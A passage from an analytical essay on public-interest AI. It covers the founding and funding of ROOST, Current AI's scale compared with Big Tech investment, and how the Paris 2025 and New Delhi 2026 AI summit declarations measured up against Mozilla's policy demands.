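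Larger backers then turned the research into an organisation. ROOST started with $28 million and nine founding partners. Four were companies: Google, OpenAI, the chat service Discord and the games platform Roblox. The other five were philanthropic, including the AI Collaborative, the McGovern Foundation and the organisations of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Schmidt's staff helped set up the nonprofit within a few months. François listed Mozilla first among the launch partners, a wider group that also included Microsoft, Wikimedia and Hugging Face.

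These organisations wanted to correct a market failure. Every service that lets people post or generate content has to deal with abuse, but only the largest can afford to build good tools for it. The social network Bluesky said that matching the protection on established platforms takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars". OpenAI's representative complained that companies keep rebuilding tools that already exist.

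Discord had another reason to take part. It had once lost access to Smyte, a commercial service it used against abuse, and could have kept a working copy if Smyte had been open source. Surman claimed the same advantage for governments that use open models. Releasing a tool for finding abusive messages is much less dangerous than releasing a model, because the tool does little harm if misused.

ROOST planned to build and maintain separate components that services could combine, and to send technical experts to help install them. Its first priority was child protection. Two of its launch partners, Common Crawl and the Rescue Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could help developers remove child sexual abuse material from training data, a problem that participants had raised at Mozilla's Paris workshop. Common Crawl collects web pages that many developers use to train models, and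 the Rescue Lab writes free software for child-safety teams and investigators. Roblox, which had already released a model that detects abuse in voice chat, agreed to help chair the technical committee.

Surman said that ROOST could provide the kind of public infrastructure that the Mozilla, Linux and Apache foundations built for the earlier internet. The comparison is reasonable for small companies, which need similar tools and gain little from developing them separately. It is weaker in that spammers and abusers can study an open filter to find ways around it, whereas people rarely try to outwit an operating system. Services can reduce this risk by keeping their own settings and block lists private. The tools will also need ongoing updates, so ROOST will need steady funding long after the first versions are ready.

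### The €109 billion and the question of scale

Baker's post mentioned Current AI and ROOST alongside a far larger announcement, the €109 billion for AI infrastructure in France. For comparison, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025.

| Sum | What it pays for | Relative to Current AI's $400 million |
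|---|---|---|
| $3.2 million | Current AI's first grants | 0.8% |
| $28 million | ROOST's initial funding | 7% |
| $2.5 billion | Current AI's target for five years | About 6 times |
| €109 billion (about $112 billion) | AI infrastructure in France | 280 times |
| About $410 billion | Capital investment by four American companies in 2025 | More than 1,000 times |

In 2025, the four companies invested as much as Current AI's launch fund every eight and a half hours on average. Some of that money went to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but excluding it would not change the comparison much. Even if Current AI reaches its target, it will have about $500 million a year, or 0.12% of what the four companies spent in 2025.

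Current AI looks bigger when compared with other public projects. Mozilla had estimated that public AI labs received over $850 million in five years, and Current AI hopes to raise almost three times as much, also over five years. When a journalist asked whether $3.2 million in grants could make a difference, Bdeir replied that judging by scale was "the Big Tech paradigm".

Her reply is convincing for datasets. A few hundred thousand dollars can pay for many recordings in a language that no company plans to serve, and the data will remain useful as models improve. Current AI can also avoid some large costs by using what others have paid for, as it did with Apertus. The Swiss AI Initiative, which produced that model, allocated 8.5 million hours of chip time in a single round of research projects. But Current AI also wants to offer the public an alternative to commercial AI, and scale matters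 a great deal there because each additional chatbot user adds to the computing bill. Companies that give their models away to gain market share can bear that loss for years.

The €109 billion could in principle supply the missing computing power, but Lomas described it as a package of private support. Private investors normally expect a return, so they will rent the chips to customers who can pay. In the same post, Baker defined Public AI as infrastructure beyond private, purely profit-driven AI, and a privately financed data centre does not fit that description. It also does not meet the Mozilla Foundation's fuller definition, because private ownership does not guarantee open access or priority for uses the market neglects.

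Baker was therefore wrong to count the €109 billion as progress for Public AI, although it may help make the industry less concentrated in one part of the world, which her post also called for. Data centres in France give European developers more places to train and run their models, and some of them, such as Mistral, release their weights. The French government could turn part of the investment into Public AI by reserving some of the computing power for researchers and nonprofits, for example in exchange for providing land or electricity.

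### Companies that fund an alternative to themselves

Google is a core partner in Current AI, which wants to provide an alternative to the kind of AI Google sells. Google is also a founding partner of ROOST, which Mozilla described as both a complement and a counterpoint to the big commercial labs. OpenAI, another of those labs, helped to found ROOST.

A company can influence an organisation it funds without giving orders. Staff who hope for another donation may avoid work that would embarrass the donor. The risk is greatest in Current AI's accountability work, because a serious programme of audits would eventually have to examine Google's products. Companies can also cite their donations when governments consider stricter measures against them. Mozilla's own plan for public AI included antitrust action, which Google has little reason to welcome.

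Bdeir answers that the backers are "not investors, they're funders", and so do not expect a financial return. This removes the pressure on Current AI to make a profit, but a company might still want other benefits, such as a good reputation or a lenient auditor. François points out that ROOST is a nonprofit and "not a corporate membership organization", and that foundations helped to start it alongside the companies. A mixture of funders helps because ROOST could more easily survive the loss of any one of them.

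Some nonprofits have formal rules limiting donors' control over how their money is used. Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups, accepts its main corporate funding only as general support that donors cannot tie to a particular programme, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. A similar rule at Current AI would protect individual audits, though a company could still decline to renew its support.

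The objection is weaker against ROOST. Large platforms gain little by keeping tools against child abuse from their smaller rivals, and they have code and experience that a new nonprofit would need years to acquire. Outsiders can inspect the software ROOST publishes, and if a funder steered the project badly, they could take the code and continue without that funder. Current AI mainly decides what to fund, and outsiders cannot see which grants it decides not to make. It could answer part of the objection by publishing how much each company gives and keeping corporate money out of its audits.

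## How the summit declaration compared with Mozilla's agenda

Nonprofits like Current AI can build some of the public alternatives Mozilla wanted, but only governments can enforce competition law or impose rules on companies. On 11 February 2025, the governments at the summit jointly issued the Paris declaration, which the Élysée, the French president's office, published as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). They adopted much of Mozilla's vocabulary about openness and the public interest, but promised no new enforcement.

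### What the governments signed

The declaration has no legal force. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the member states approved it as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. The vote ended on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, so governments had probably settled most of the wording by then. If Mozilla influenced the text, it did so during the months of preparation rather than at the summit. A footnote limits the declaration to civil uses of AI.

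The signatories listed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation without market concentration;
- good effects on jobs and economic growth;
- sustainability for people and the planet;
- international cooperation on governance.

The signatories also announced a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" to support digital public goods, the part of the declaration closest to Mozilla's idea of public AI. Its founding members were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The signatories did not name Current AI, but the platform is probably the same initiative. The MacArthur Foundation reported that ten governments had committed to supporting Current AI before the summit, and the four it named are all founding members of the platform.

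Counts of the signatories differ because the list changed and because it mixed countries with organisations. The Élysée's list has 73 numbered entries, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57 countries and 15 other bodies. A day later, Canada issued a version through the newswire CNW (2025) that added Cambodia and left out most of the organisations. The best available count is the 60 signatories in that version, made up of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the American think tank CSIS, gives a total of 61 countries and regional blocs but does not list them.

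Several organisations outside government signed the first version, including Hugging Face and the European consumer group BEUC. Mozilla did not sign it, although Baker had sat on the summit's steering committee.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States gave no immediate reason for not signing the declaration, Reuters reported. Most commentators have looked for one in Vice President JD Vance's summit speech, which was about AI policy in general. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also criticised the European Union's rules on online content and privacy, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology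 companies.

*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, gives a more specific explanation. It cites a report in The Times that the United States had demanded a text without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final declaration does not mention existential risk, but its signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and cited several UN initiatives. If The Times was right, they ignored two of the three American conditions, neither of which concerned open AI.

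Vance told governments that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, they should consider whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Mozilla's 2023 letter had similarly warned that the wrong rules could concentrate power in the industry. But Mozilla wanted antitrust action against dominant companies, most of which are American, while Vance warned other countries not to put pressure on them.

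Vallance (2025), a minister, explained Britain's decision not to sign the declaration in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. He said the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and thought the text avoided harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated both points almost word for word in a July letter and added that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. A Downing Street spokesman, quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, denied that Britain was following Washington.

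Some observers doubted Britain's reasons for refusing to sign the declaration. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, John Tasioulas attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States. The government's complaint about national security is accurate, since the declaration does not cover it, but the footnote restricting the text to civil uses followed the practice of earlier summits, the first of which Britain had hosted.

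### The text beside Mozilla's demands

The first, second and fourth demands below come from the Mozilla Foundation's petition, and the third from Mozilla's December 2024 workshop in Paris. The last comes from Nabiha Syed's assessment after the summit, so governments could not have been responding to it.

| Mozilla's demand | Wording in the declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Openness, including open-source collaboration | "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" | Adopted in general words |
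| Policies to prevent monopolies | "avoiding market concentration" | Adopted in general words |
| Investment in data and compute, with access for smaller developers | A platform for projects in "data", "compute" and other areas | Adopted |
| Enforceable regulation instead of self-regulation | "we note the voluntary commitments" of earlier summits | Absent |
| A decision-making role for civil society | "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" | Absent |

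The declaration never uses the words "open source." Its phrase "open AI models" is vague enough to cover open-weight models, which Mozilla's Mark Surman compared to street hotdogs. Its reference to national frameworks also lets each government keep its existing restrictions. China and the members of the European Union could therefore endorse the same wording without agreeing on what a developer should disclose.

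Governments agreed with Mozilla that market concentration is a problem, but they adopted none of its proposed remedies. They mentioned market concentration in a sentence about helping innovation to thrive, and did not commit to antitrust action or to favouring open systems in public purchasing.

Data and compute are the only area where a demand led to an organisation with work to do, but only nine of the 58 countries were founding members of the platform, and the declaration includes no funding figures.

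The platform will also support audits, which could make developers more accountable, but it cannot require a company to undergo one. The signatories noted the promises that companies had made at earlier summits without endorsing self-regulation outright, but they added no means of enforcing those promises. Mozilla had not pressed for binding rules in its own texts for the summit either.

The promise of dialogue with civil society reflects how the French and Indian organisers had prepared the summit. Singh and Verdier report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the working group on governance included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The civil society organisations outnumbered the companies but held fewer than a fifth of the places.

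### A stronger charter with ten signatories

On the same day, the platform's nine founding member countries and Switzerland endorsed a separate text, *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025). The charter is much closer to Mozilla's position than the declaration is.

Its signatories said that openness helps science, innovation and competition. They also complained that openness in AI depends largely on "a few actors' decision to partly open their foundation models", a more diplomatic version of Surman's objection to open-weight models. They wanted standards, tools and best practices to support open models, and public goods and infrastructure as an alternative to market concentration. They did not use the words "open source" either.

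On accountability, the ten countries called for the enforcement of existing national and international rules. This goes further than noting voluntary commitments, though it creates no new obligation for companies. They also recognised that nobody should develop or deploy AI where it is incompatible with international human rights law. The digital rights group Access Now criticised the summit for falling short of UN resolutions on this point. The charter therefore addresses part of its complaint, but only for ten countries.

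The charter's signatories favoured smaller models for local needs and, unlike many in the debate about public AI, thought high-quality, well-governed data was a greater bottleneck than computing power. Martin Tisné had made the same argument for Current AI.

In *The AI Action Summit Civil Society's Possible Impact* (2025), Creative Commons wrote that the charter "says all of the right things" but lacked wide support and meaningful steps towards carrying it out. The charter's only deadline supports this criticism, because it is for further planning. The ten countries gave themselves until 30 June 2025 to identify their contributions and agree on shared objectives. The United States and China, which have the most powerful AI companies, did not endorse the charter, so it did not commit them to anything.

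### Baker's verdict and Syed's

Mitchell Baker called the summit "a milestone for open and Public AI" in her post for Mozilla on 12 February. As evidence, she cited the new organisations and investments and two speeches, but she did not mention the declaration. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had spoken of collaborative, open-source solutions as part of a European approach to AI. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had called for open-source systems to increase trust and transparency and reduce bias. Both leaders were more explicit about open source in these speeches than in the declaration they signed.

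Baker also saw a growing recognition that openness is essential to AI safety. The declaration offers little support for this, since it lists "open" and "safe" among the qualities AI should have without stating that one helps to achieve the other. ROOST is better evidence for her claim, because its backers acted on the idea that shared tools improve safety.

Nabiha Syed was more cautious. Digital Journal's *How to build AI as a force for social good?* (2025) reports that she welcomed the attention to public interest AI and named Current AI and ROOST as signs of progress. But according to the article, "follow-through is what matters". Syed said governments and companies now had to keep their commitments to openness and transparency and invest in the initiatives they had launched, and she wanted the public to hold them to account.

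Syed went further than Baker on power, arguing that inviting civil society was not enough and that nonprofits, activists and community leaders needed a real seat where decisions are made. Baker also asked for a seat at the next summit, but for organisations that, like Mozilla, campaign for open and public AI. Syed also warned that AI was advancing without enough guardrails.

The two verdicts are compatible, since Baker also wrote that there was more work to do. They differ mainly because Baker compared Paris with Bletchley, against which it was a clear improvement, while Syed judged it by what governments and companies would do next. Syed's standard is more useful for a declaration that nobody can enforce. Baker had also helped steer the summit, which gave her some reason to judge it kindly.

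### Critics who wanted more public control, and critics who wanted more safety

Other campaigners shared many of Mozilla's aims but were much less satisfied with the summit. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* called it a missed opportunity to challenge the "bigger-is-better" mentality of large technology companies. The group, which studies the social effects of automated systems, wanted targeted, sustainable AI instead of massive general-purpose models controlled by a handful of firms. The ten countries that preferred smaller models in the charter partly agreed with AlgorithmWatch, but the summit's largest announcement, €109 billion for AI infrastructure in France, favored large-scale AI.

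ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group, objected in *AI Summit* that the summit had amplified industry and sidelined civil society, which faced high costs and opaque invitation procedures. Few campaign groups had Mozilla's access to the organisers, so Baker's good opinion of the process is weak evidence of how open it was to others.

Attendees who spoke to Computer Weekly for its *AI Action Summit review* held views between Baker's and the critics'. They found the emphasis on AI as an open, public asset promising, but worried that there was little to prevent power from becoming more centralised.

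RUSI criticised the summit on different grounds, describing a leaked draft of the declaration as vague and fluffy, with only a cursory allusion to the aims of the Bletchley summit. The final version did little to address this. The signatories gave safety one short paragraph, in which they praised the earlier summits and promised to keep working on transparency and risks to information integrity. They did not repeat the Bletchley declaration's warning about catastrophic harm.

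Tasioulas welcomed this change as a shift from existential threats towards human rights, sustainability and work. But a declaration can cover both kinds of harm, so governments did not have to choose between them. The omission also weakened the case for openness, because governments endorsed open models without answering the strongest objection to open weights, which is that very capable models could be misused.

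### Other reasons for the turn towards openness

Influences other than Mozilla also pushed governments towards open AI. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its new reasoning model freely available, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, according to Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. This gave governments outside the United States an example of an open model that could compete with leading American models.

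DeepSeek probably made the speeches more enthusiastic, but it cannot explain the summit's agenda, because the organisers' work on public interest AI and Mozilla's campaign had both begun months earlier. China's vice minister of technology had also already backed open-source AI at Bletchley. PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* notes that critics see China's support for open source as a way to spread Beijing's influence. Vance told the summit that cheap technology from authoritarian countries could leave a nation dependent on those countries.

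The hosts' economic interests explain the declaration's support for openness better than Mozilla's advocacy does, since both France and India had good reasons to favour it anyway. France's best-known AI company, Mistral, releases open models, and support for them helps it compete with larger American firms. AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that the organisers hoped to attract investment and make Europe a credible contender. India had no company to match OpenAI or Google, but many of its developers could adapt free models to Indian languages.

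These interests are also consistent with what the declaration left out, since open models help French and Indian companies while strict regulation might burden them. Macron called for less red tape in his closing speech, although he added that some regulation was necessary for people to trust AI. The declaration came closest to Mozilla's demands where they matched the hosts' industrial policy.

### New Delhi, February 2026

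Baker had written that the next summit, in India, would be a critical moment to review progress on the Paris announcements. Mozilla's message there was more economic than it had been in Paris. In an announcement the week before the event, Surman said countries could keep renting AI from a few global corporations or "take back control" (Mozilla, 2026). He wanted them to leave India ready to invest meaningfully in open-source AI, as a path to sovereignty and lower costs.

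Mozilla organised three official events, on competition, digital sovereignty, and AI and creativity. For the third, the Mozilla Foundation worked with the Indian organisation G5A to bring together Bollywood filmmakers, artists and technologists. A second petition, the foundation's *Add Your Name*, again rejects self-regulation, repeats the four demands of the earlier petition and adds respect for artists. It is undated and doesn't mention a summit, but the new theme of creativity and some of the wording also appear in the announcement for New Delhi.

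The governments in New Delhi mentioned open source, which the Paris declaration had not. In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they agreed that "open-source AI applications" and other accessible approaches could, "where appropriate", help AI systems spread and adapt across sectors. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, welcomed this in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), arguing that countries gain most in the long run from using a technology widely and that open source suits that aim.

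But an application is only the top layer of an AI system. A hospital using an open-source program that sends every question to a closed American model would be no less dependent on the model's owner. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders' Declaration Means* points out that open-source software still relies on other layers, including computing infrastructure, where large technology companies concentrate their investment. The Paris phrase, "open AI models", was stronger in this respect because it referred to the models themselves.

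The New Delhi declaration was a step back on Mozilla's other demands. The governments left out market concentration. They took note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources. Nearly everything else they announced is also voluntary, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short text. They also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for security, whereas Mozilla's petition calls for enforceable regulation.

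The New Delhi declaration was weaker than the Paris one but attracted more support. Ninety countries endorsed it, including China, Russia, and the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. The European Union and IFAD, a UN agency for rural development, also endorsed it. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the summits' purpose shifted from public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure in Paris to diffusion, adoption and development in New Delhi. Wider use of AI is an easy goal for governments to share, even when they disagree about regulating AI companies.

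On 20 February, Linda Griffin gave Mozilla's verdict in its *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026). She saw "undeniable recognition" of the role of open source and urged governments to write strategies for promoting and buying it. But she called market concentration the "elephant in the room" and complained that opponents of AI regulation were now using the same arguments against competition rules. She wanted rules that apply before a company does harm, because ordinary competition cases take too long in fast-moving markets.

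Griffin also suggested tracking progress on voluntary commitments over time. The governments in New Delhi did not do this for the Paris commitments, and their declaration has no update on the public interest AI platform announced a year earlier.
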